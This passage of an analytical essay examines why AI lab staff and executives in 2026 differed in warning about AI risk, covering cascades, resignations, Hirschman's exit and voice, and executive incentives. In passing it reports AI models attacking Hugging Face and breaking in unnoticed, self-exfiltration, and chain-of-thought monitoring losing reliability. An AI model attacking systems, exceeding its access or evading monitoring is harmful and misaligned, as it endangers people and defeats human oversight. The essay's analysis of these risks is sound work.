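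Kuran and Sunstein worried about the laws that public alarm can produce. One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. They thought public alarm about it had far exceeded the evidence of harm and pushed Congress into passing an expensive clean-up law. They wanted officials to consult scientific assessments of a risk before responding to the outcry.

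A simple model shows why the size of a cascade is such weak evidence of whether a danger is real. Suppose each person has a private clue about the danger, and each clue is right 60% of the time. People announce their opinions in turn, after hearing everyone before them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own clue.

Suppose the first two people both say the danger is real. The third should agree even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth knows that the third would have agreed whatever her clue was, so he is in the same position, and so is everyone after him. From the third person on, the announcements add no new information.

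The first two people will both have alarming clues 36% of the time if the danger is real (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% of the time if it isn't (0.4 × 0.4). Someone who started at 50% should now put the probability that the danger is real at 36 ÷ (36 + 16), or 69%. That figure should stay the same after a million more people join in. If instead 100 people had answered without hearing one another, and 60 had said the danger was real, the odds that it was real would be more than 3,000 to 1.

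The 169 million views are therefore no reason to believe Coxon over Sharma, or to disbelieve Coxon. Calling the reaction a cascade explains how the warning spread, but doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

Hubinger's and Marks's replies to Coxon's post carry more weight than its view count, because both men had their own evidence from working with unreleased models and held their opinions before Coxon posted. But they also share an employer, many colleagues and much of the same reading, so their opinions count for less than two fully independent ones would. The best independent evidence is material that anyone can examine, such as the accident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic.

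### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. "Exit" means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. "Voice" means staying and trying to change things by complaining, arguing or voting. "Loyalty" is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work.

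Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would also have complained most effectively. But a complaint carries more force if the person making it could leave.

Suppose ten people review a lab's launches, and the lab postpones a launch if at least four of them object. Five would object to the next model. If one of the five resigns and is replaced by someone who wouldn't object, four objectors remain and the lab still postpones the launch. If a second resigns, only three remain and the launch goes ahead. The two who left have done harm unless they can apply enough pressure from outside to make up for their lost objections.

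Some organisations produce harms that people cannot escape by leaving. A researcher who quits an AI lab, for example, is still exposed to the effects of its models. Hirschman saw that this gives people a legitimate reason to stay. It can also trap them, because the worse the organisation becomes, the more they feel they must stay to prevent something terrible. He had in mind the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their jobs. He thought the real choice for people in this position is whether to voice their objections from inside the organisation or from outside it.

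### Should worried staff leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Hinton and LeCun, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to lab researchers, many of whom had trained under him or on his work. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers himself, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue research he loved.

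His main argument was that safety teams don't slow the race enough to justify their part in it. He said their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race will happen, "put their head down" and make their own part as safe as they can, even if they think the whole project may spiral out of control.

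Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he told his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you." His interest in recruiting them doesn't make him wrong, and a real alternative is a better argument for leaving than guilt alone. But joining LawZero is different from simply resigning.

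However, some people fear that resignations leave fewer cautious people in the labs. Benton's former colleagues told him they felt that "less conscientious people" would replace them if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Bengio himself acknowledges that people inside the labs have far more information and resources for doing good.

How much a lab loses when someone resigns depends on what that person did there. Coxon trained models to be more capable, so his departure slightly slowed the work he feared, and the lab didn't lose a safety reviewer. He had also been at Anthropic too briefly to have much influence there. After leaving, he reached more people than any lab researcher before him. Bengio's advice looks sound for someone in Coxon's position.

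Robinson is a much harder case, because he wrote the rules and oversaw the reports that were meant to restrain OpenAI. If his successor is less willing to put bad news in writing, the public may learn less about the next model. But he had concluded that raising concerns internally no longer worked. 华尔街见闻 also reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers two days before his essay, accusing them of leaks. If OpenAI staff think that safety researchers who make trouble are likely to lose their jobs, the case for staying weakens.

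Hubinger's reply mattered because he still led a safety team at Anthropic. Had he already resigned, he would have been one more former employee with a grievance, like Coxon. But Coxon gave him an occasion to speak. The warning needed both someone who had left and someone who had stayed, so it would be a mistake for everyone to make the same choice. Staying has this value only if people speak, and the colleagues Coxon described were keeping quiet.

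Leaving isn't always permanent. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later ran safety at the US government's AI testing centre. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's posts, he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee, which has the final word on safety decisions, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. When he joined, he warned publicly that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon. He now has more authority over OpenAI's safety than he could have expected as a researcher there, but few people who leave will be invited back at that level.

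The most consequential exit came around the end of 2020, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over how to develop AI safely, and founded Anthropic. Anthropic has since asked for more regulation than any other lab, but its founding also added another strong competitor to the AI race.

The threat of resignations has changed a lab's decisions faster than any actual resignation. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return and said they might quit and join Microsoft. The company could not have survived their departure, and Altman was chief executive again within days. If such a threat succeeds, everyone keeps their job, whereas people who resign one at a time lose their leverage as they leave. Coxon's appeal to lab researchers was closer to this kind of threat than to Bengio's appeal. He asked whether they should "take this moment to call for different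 conditions," which they could do together and without resigning. Nobody appears to have organised such a threat over safety, and it would be harder to sustain than the one in 2023, because employees would be risking the value of their shares rather than protecting it.

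## Why do senior executives tend to change position later than their staff?

The timeline only partly supports the idea, suggested by staff letters and resignations, that worried employees speak up first and their bosses eventually follow.

| | Staff, in open letters | Chief executives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling AI a threat to humanity | May 2023, in the statement on extinction | Altman in 2015; Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May 2023 |
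| Asking for rules | March 2023, when a few DeepMind researchers signed the call for a six-month pause | Musk in the same letter; Altman in May 2023; Amodei that July |
| Backing a binding bill | September 2024, for SB 1047 | Musk, and more cautiously Amodei, in August 2024; OpenAI, Google and Meta objected |
| Wanting everyone to slow down, or the means to do it | A few in March 2023; over 1,100 in July 2026 | Musk in March 2023; Hassabis and Amodei, on conditions, in January 2026 |

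Altman called for AI regulation before OpenAI existed, so he wasn't following its staff. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls a 2015 blog post in which he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In a follow-up that March, he argued that governments should regulate its development.

A few employees did move before their executives on pausing. The March 2023 letter asked governments to impose a pause if the labs wouldn't agree to one quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman criticised it for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause." The extinction statement he signed two months later didn't mention pausing.

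By January 2026, however, two chief executives, Hassabis and Amodei, had gone further in public than most of their employees. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei also preferred a slowdown but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The staff letter asking for the means to slow down appeared six months later.

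Comparing a chief executive with the first employee to speak is also unfair to the executive, because a lab has one chief executive and thousands of employees. If a chief executive and 1,000 employees all changed their minds at random times, the chief executive would be first only once in 1,001 cases. Finding an employee who spoke earlier is therefore almost no evidence that executives tend to move later. A fairer test compares the chief executive with the typical employee. Amodei was early by that test, since he signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, when about 90% of Anthropic's employees had not.

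The evidence supports a narrower claim, that some staff have backed proposals their companies or executives opposed. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed SB 1047 while their companies fought it, and some at Meta signed the pacing letter while Zuckerberg rejected the idea. Altman asked for licensing early, then retreated, and returned late to supporting regulation. Staff organised no large letter in 2025, so we can't tell whether their support weakened along with his.

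### Belief, position or action?

On the evening Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote about AI developers' fears of extinction: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, executives' beliefs don't lag behind their staff's.

Marks leads a safety team at Anthropic, so he often talks to senior people there. He knows much less about senior people at Meta or Google. Anthropic may also be unusual, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and still run the company, while many junior employees joined after it became rich and famous. His remark describes how worried people were in September 2026, so we can't tell from it who became worried first.

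Coxon's account is compatible with Marks's, though it seems to point the other way. He described executives and senior researchers who voice fear privately but "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible." Both men describe fear among senior people, and Coxon adds that they soften it in public. Coxon named nobody and had been at Anthropic only briefly, but the Axios journalists who reported his resignation had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the labs, and said those people sounded increasingly spooked.

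By his own account, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was alarmed about AI three years before he set out his concerns in full. In *An Alien Mind*, he recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that reason. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines much smarter than themselves, and "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this." He published the essay on 6 September 2026. He had signed the staff letter that July and may have warned people in other ways in the meantime.

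Executives and staff also used different language that summer. Altman and Leo Gao, a researcher at his company, both wanted to pace AI development, but Gao sounded more urgent. On a podcast, Altman had spoken mildly of giving society time to adapt. Gao compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," Axios reported.

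Companies take longest to change what they do. Pachocki wanted to turn the labs' voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development," which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In the same essay he said OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because it saw this as the only way to stay at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters two days later that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

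Senior executives seem to have believed in the danger early, but they described it cautiously and were late to restrain their own companies. Insiders and outside critics have offered at least six explanations, each with slightly different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Money and investors | Executives soften their warnings when they are raising money |
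| Speaking for a company | Executives sound milder than senior colleagues who know the same facts |
| Selection | Executives go on disagreeing with their critics, however long we wait |
| Self-justification | Founders commit more heavily after bad news than people who joined later |
| Filtered bad news | Executives worry less than the staff below them |
| Waiting for rivals | Executives ask for rules early but restrain their own companies late |

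### Money and investors

Executives have to raise the money that keeps a lab running, so they might avoid frightening investors. Marks lists commercial incentives among the reasons developers continue despite the risk. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

Altman's record in 2024 fits this explanation. That September he published an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, which didn't mention extinction and spelled out only one downside, disruption to jobs. Nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. But ChatGPT had been in use for almost two years without a catastrophe, so he may have become less worried.

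Executives' personal wealth explains their delay less than their company's need for money does. Altman told senators in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, yet two years later he asked for less regulation than before. Many ordinary employees own shares, or will if they stay, so fear of lowering the share price should keep them quiet too. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares before he spoke out, but few of his colleagues have given up theirs.

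Amodei is the hardest case for this account to explain. He called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October. If executives soften their warnings to please investors, we would expect him to have softened his before the listing, but he strengthened them. Two months earlier, Axios had observed that the people with "the most to lose from an AI slowdown" were lobbying hardest for regulation.

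A share sale can even encourage executives to be frank about risk. Nolan points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI will have to tell investors about the risks they face, perhaps including existential ones. A company that has publicly warned about a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. Financial incentives therefore explain the labs' continued training of new models better than they explain what executives say.

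### Speaking for a company

Few people treat an engineer's posts as company policy, but a chief executive's words can move a share price, anger a government or turn up in court, as Altman's and Amodei's did in September's antitrust suit. Marks could post in a personal capacity, but a chief executive could not credibly claim to do so.

Changing position also carried a high political risk. In early September the Trump administration persuaded the G20 countries to back guidelines for lighter AI regulation. Trump then told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*. Around the same time, Altman told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits to the public. Within days, Axios counted him among the OpenAI leaders warning that AI was entering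 a scary, uncontrollable phase. He may well believe both, but he chose which to stress to each audience.

Staff face a weaker version of the same pressure. Researchers usually need their employer's permission to talk to journalists, and they can lose it if their comments lead to a hostile headline. They can reduce this risk by using jargon, because "self-exfiltration" alarms fewer people than talk of a model escaping from its data centre. Senior staff below the chief executive can also hold back. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a personal essay on AI agents that might earn money, buy computing power and operate beyond human control. Around then, he admitted that he had been holding back.

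Mild language doesn't always hide a stronger belief, though. Zvi Mowshowitz finds it frustrating that Amodei "feels obligated" to open his essays with AI's great potential. Amodei gives a personal reason. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He has also been blunt about the risk, telling a Washington audience in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." A year later Evan Hubinger, one of his own safety leads, caused widespread alarm by putting the chance of extinction above 10%. The two figures cover different outcomes, but it's hard to read Amodei's as an attempt to hide his fear.

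Altman speaks for OpenAI, and the risk that his statements could harm the company explains his retreat on licensing better than its need for money does. OpenAI was raising large sums in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but he changed his position only after a government that disliked regulation had taken office.

### Who ends up in charge

People who think that nobody should build powerful AI don't found companies to build it, and those who come to think so later tend to leave. This can make a company's leadership look less worried even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose five of a lab's ten senior researchers want to stop and four of those five resign. The share who want to stop falls from half to one in six.

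Something like this happened at OpenAI, which lost Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and several other senior safety researchers in 2024. At Anthropic, selection worked the other way, because its founders had left OpenAI. This difference could explain why Marks sees the most concern at the top of his company, while Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake.

Altman, Musk and Amodei all feared AI before they founded their present AI companies, so lab founders weren't selected for being calm about it. They also believed that they should build it, and someone who only feared it would have chosen a different career. In the second of his pacing essays, Amodei describes the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all." Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, which gives anyone who believes it a reason to become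 one of them.

The selection explanation predicts a lasting disagreement, whereas the others predict a delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's reply to Amodei's November essay, supports the selection explanation. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that the right domestic choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. The two disagree about how hard the problem is, and Amodei, who has been thinking about AI risk for a decade, is unlikely to adopt Lifland's view within a few months.

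### "If not us, someone worse"

Executives also have a reason to believe their own lab must stay in the race. Amodei writes that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers." Coxon said Anthropic's staff kept racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

A founder's belief that their lab is the most responsible one might be true, but it can be true of at most one lab. It's also convenient, because a founder who gave it up would have to ask whether the company should exist. Psychologists call the tendency to defend one's past choices self-justification. The best-known experiment on how it affects business decisions is half a century old.

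For *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as the financial vice-president of an imaginary company whose profits were falling. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that a different manager had already made that choice. All the students then saw results for the next five years, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured how much went to the one that had received the first $10 million.

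| Average second investment in the chosen division | It had done well | It had done badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student had chosen it | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Another manager had chosen it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Only the students whose own first choice had turned out badly gave the division much more than $10 million, the amount it would have received in an even split. Bad results raised the second investment by $3.9 million among students who had made the first one, and by only about $1 million among the rest. Staw concluded that people put more money into a failing choice partly to prove that it had been reasonable. Later studies haven't always found the effect.

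His result suggests that AI founders should find it harder to slow down than employees who joined later, because the founders made the original decision. OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 looks a little like this. It paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face, then started work on a much more powerful model before the end of the month.

But the experiment is a poor match for the labs. Staw's students were spending imaginary money on a division that had disappointed commercially, while the labs' products were selling extremely well, which is reason enough to invest more. The students also had no competitors. And Altman and Amodei both publicly asked for slower development after the summer's bad news, the opposite of what self-justification predicts. Self-justification may still protect their belief that their own labs should keep building. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic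 would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. If Staw is right, a founder would be among the last people there to reach that conclusion.

### When denial spreads

Staw studied people who decided alone. In *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou used a mathematical model to examine how a whole organisation can ignore bad news. In the model, what people expect to happen later affects how they feel now. Ignoring a warning therefore spares them some dread, but leads them to make worse decisions.

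His main result is that denial spreads when other people's denial makes the bad news worse for me, because I then have more reason to look away too. If their denial makes my future better, the truth becomes easier to face and denial limits itself. That could happen when overconfident colleagues keep working hard on a project that is still worth finishing.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a researcher sees evidence that her project is dangerous. Facing it causes her dread equal to half the harm she expects, while ignoring it leads to mistakes that leave her 2 units worse off.

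| What her colleagues do | Harm she expects | Cost of facing the news | Cost of ignoring it | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the news and stop | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Face it |
| Ignore the news and carry on | 6 | 3 | 2 | Ignore it |

She ignores the news whenever the expected harm is above 4. If all her colleagues reason the same way, the group can settle into either realism or denial given the same evidence.

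The race between labs fits Bénabou's condition unusually well. If rivals ignore a danger and carry on, everyone is worse off, and a lab that accepts the danger has to live with something it can't prevent alone. So denial should spread easily from lab to lab.

However, lab leaders don't deny the main danger, since they have signed statements about extinction. If they share a delusion, it must be about something more comfortable, such as how well their safety plans will work. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to argue that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, and that both companies hope more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. That hope could be correct, but people who had already decided to build the models would also want to believe it.

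Pachocki's essay is evidence against simple denial even here. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and he disclosed that the company's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing." A research leader in denial about his safety plan would be unlikely to publish its biggest weakness.

Bénabou also considered hierarchies, where employees depend more on their leaders' decisions than leaders depend on theirs. He predicted that both realism and delusion would spread from the top down there, which contradicts the idea that staff become realistic first and then persuade their leaders. Anthropic's high share of signatories fits this prediction, but people worried about AI also choose to work there, so the same pattern could appear without any influence from leaders.

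### Bad news on its way up

In many organisations, people at each level soften bad news a little before passing it up. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

Marks reports that lab executives are more worried than their engineers, the opposite of the pattern at NASA. NASA's managers depended on engineers to explain the danger, but Amodei, Hassabis and Pachocki are researchers who can judge much of the evidence themselves. Altman is not a researcher, but news of the Hugging Face attack reached him and shook him.

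In the labs' worst information failures of 2026, developers at both OpenAI and Anthropic at first failed to notice their models' break-ins, so they had nothing to report to executives. Filtering might still delay news of smaller failures, especially at a company as large as Google or Meta, but it doesn't explain why executives generally change position later than their staff.

### Waiting until rivals are bound

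Executives themselves cite competition as the reason. Hassabis said at Davos that a pause would need international collaboration. Altman told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials. In the two-lab game, each executive is refusing to be the only one who paces.

Competition is often used to excuse too much. A lab that fears being overtaken has a good reason not to slow down alone, but no reason to avoid asking for a law that would slow everyone. If anything, it should ask early and loudly. Competition between American labs can therefore explain why their actions came so late, but not why Altman opposed pre-approval in 2025. Competition with China can explain his opposition, which he justified by citing America's lead.

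The evidence from 2026 mostly fits. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman asked for coordinated restraint months before any of their companies delayed much work, and the delays that followed lasted weeks. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were required. He also hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace before shared rules existed, so he didn't think a lab must always wait for those rules.

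Lifland thinks executives shouldn't wait for an agreement before pausing, because a pause might produce one. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, with negotiations to follow. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Who is right depends largely on how China would respond to a pause, which nobody has tested.

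### Chief executives and chief scientists

A chief scientist sees roughly the same unreleased models as the chief executive and usually has a lot of money at stake too, but speaks for the company less often. Comparing the two helps show whether executives change position later because of their public role or because of their information or wealth.

| Company | Chief executive in 2026 | Research or strategy leaders in 2026 | Visible gap |
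| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the pacing letter and asked for mandatory testing | Jared Kaplan, chief science officer, signed | None |
| OpenAI | Altman was not a prominent signatory, but spoke in favour of pacing and proposed an international regulator | Pachocki signed, then asked for mandated safety bars | Small |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis was not a prominent signatory, but had said he would support a universal pause | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer, signed | Small |
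| Meta | Zuckerberg rejected pacing | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist, signed | Large |

Ignorance at the top is unlikely to explain the small gap at OpenAI. The people who signed would need to have known things that Altman didn't, but he and Pachocki work closely together and the company helped to shape the letter. The consequences of speaking for a company explain the gap more easily, since Altman supported the letter's aim without becoming one of its leading names. It's also hard to call him late, because he published his plan for an international regulator in July, seven weeks before Pachocki's essay.

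Research leaders don't always support regulation before chief executives do, and their positions depend more on the person than on the job title. In 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was more hostile to AI regulation than most chief executives. His successor as the company's leading scientist signed the pacing letter.

Positions on regulation differ more between companies than between ranks. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts how, within five days in the last week of July 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted open models, Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing, and Zuckerberg argued for giving everyone access to superintelligence. Rank can't explain their disagreement, since all three hold the same one. Selection can explain it, because each of them built or joined a company that suited what he already believed. Their positions also fit their business interests, since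 Nvidia sells more chips if more companies can build AI, and Meta has spent years promoting models that anyone can download.

The consequences of speaking for a company, the wait for rivals and selection are therefore the best-supported explanations, but each explains a different part of the record. Altman changed position more closely in line with politics than with any evidence about AI. Labs delayed training after the calls for everyone to slow down, as we would expect if they were reluctant to go first. Money probably strengthens both effects. Self-justification and shared denial remain plausible, but testing them would require knowing what executives privately thought before and after the summer's incidents.

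Zuckerberg may not belong in this comparison, because calling him late assumes he will eventually agree with his chief scientist, and nothing he has said so far suggests he will. In 2016 an interviewer asked him whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical." Ten years later he still thought concentrated control of AI was a greater danger than AI itself.
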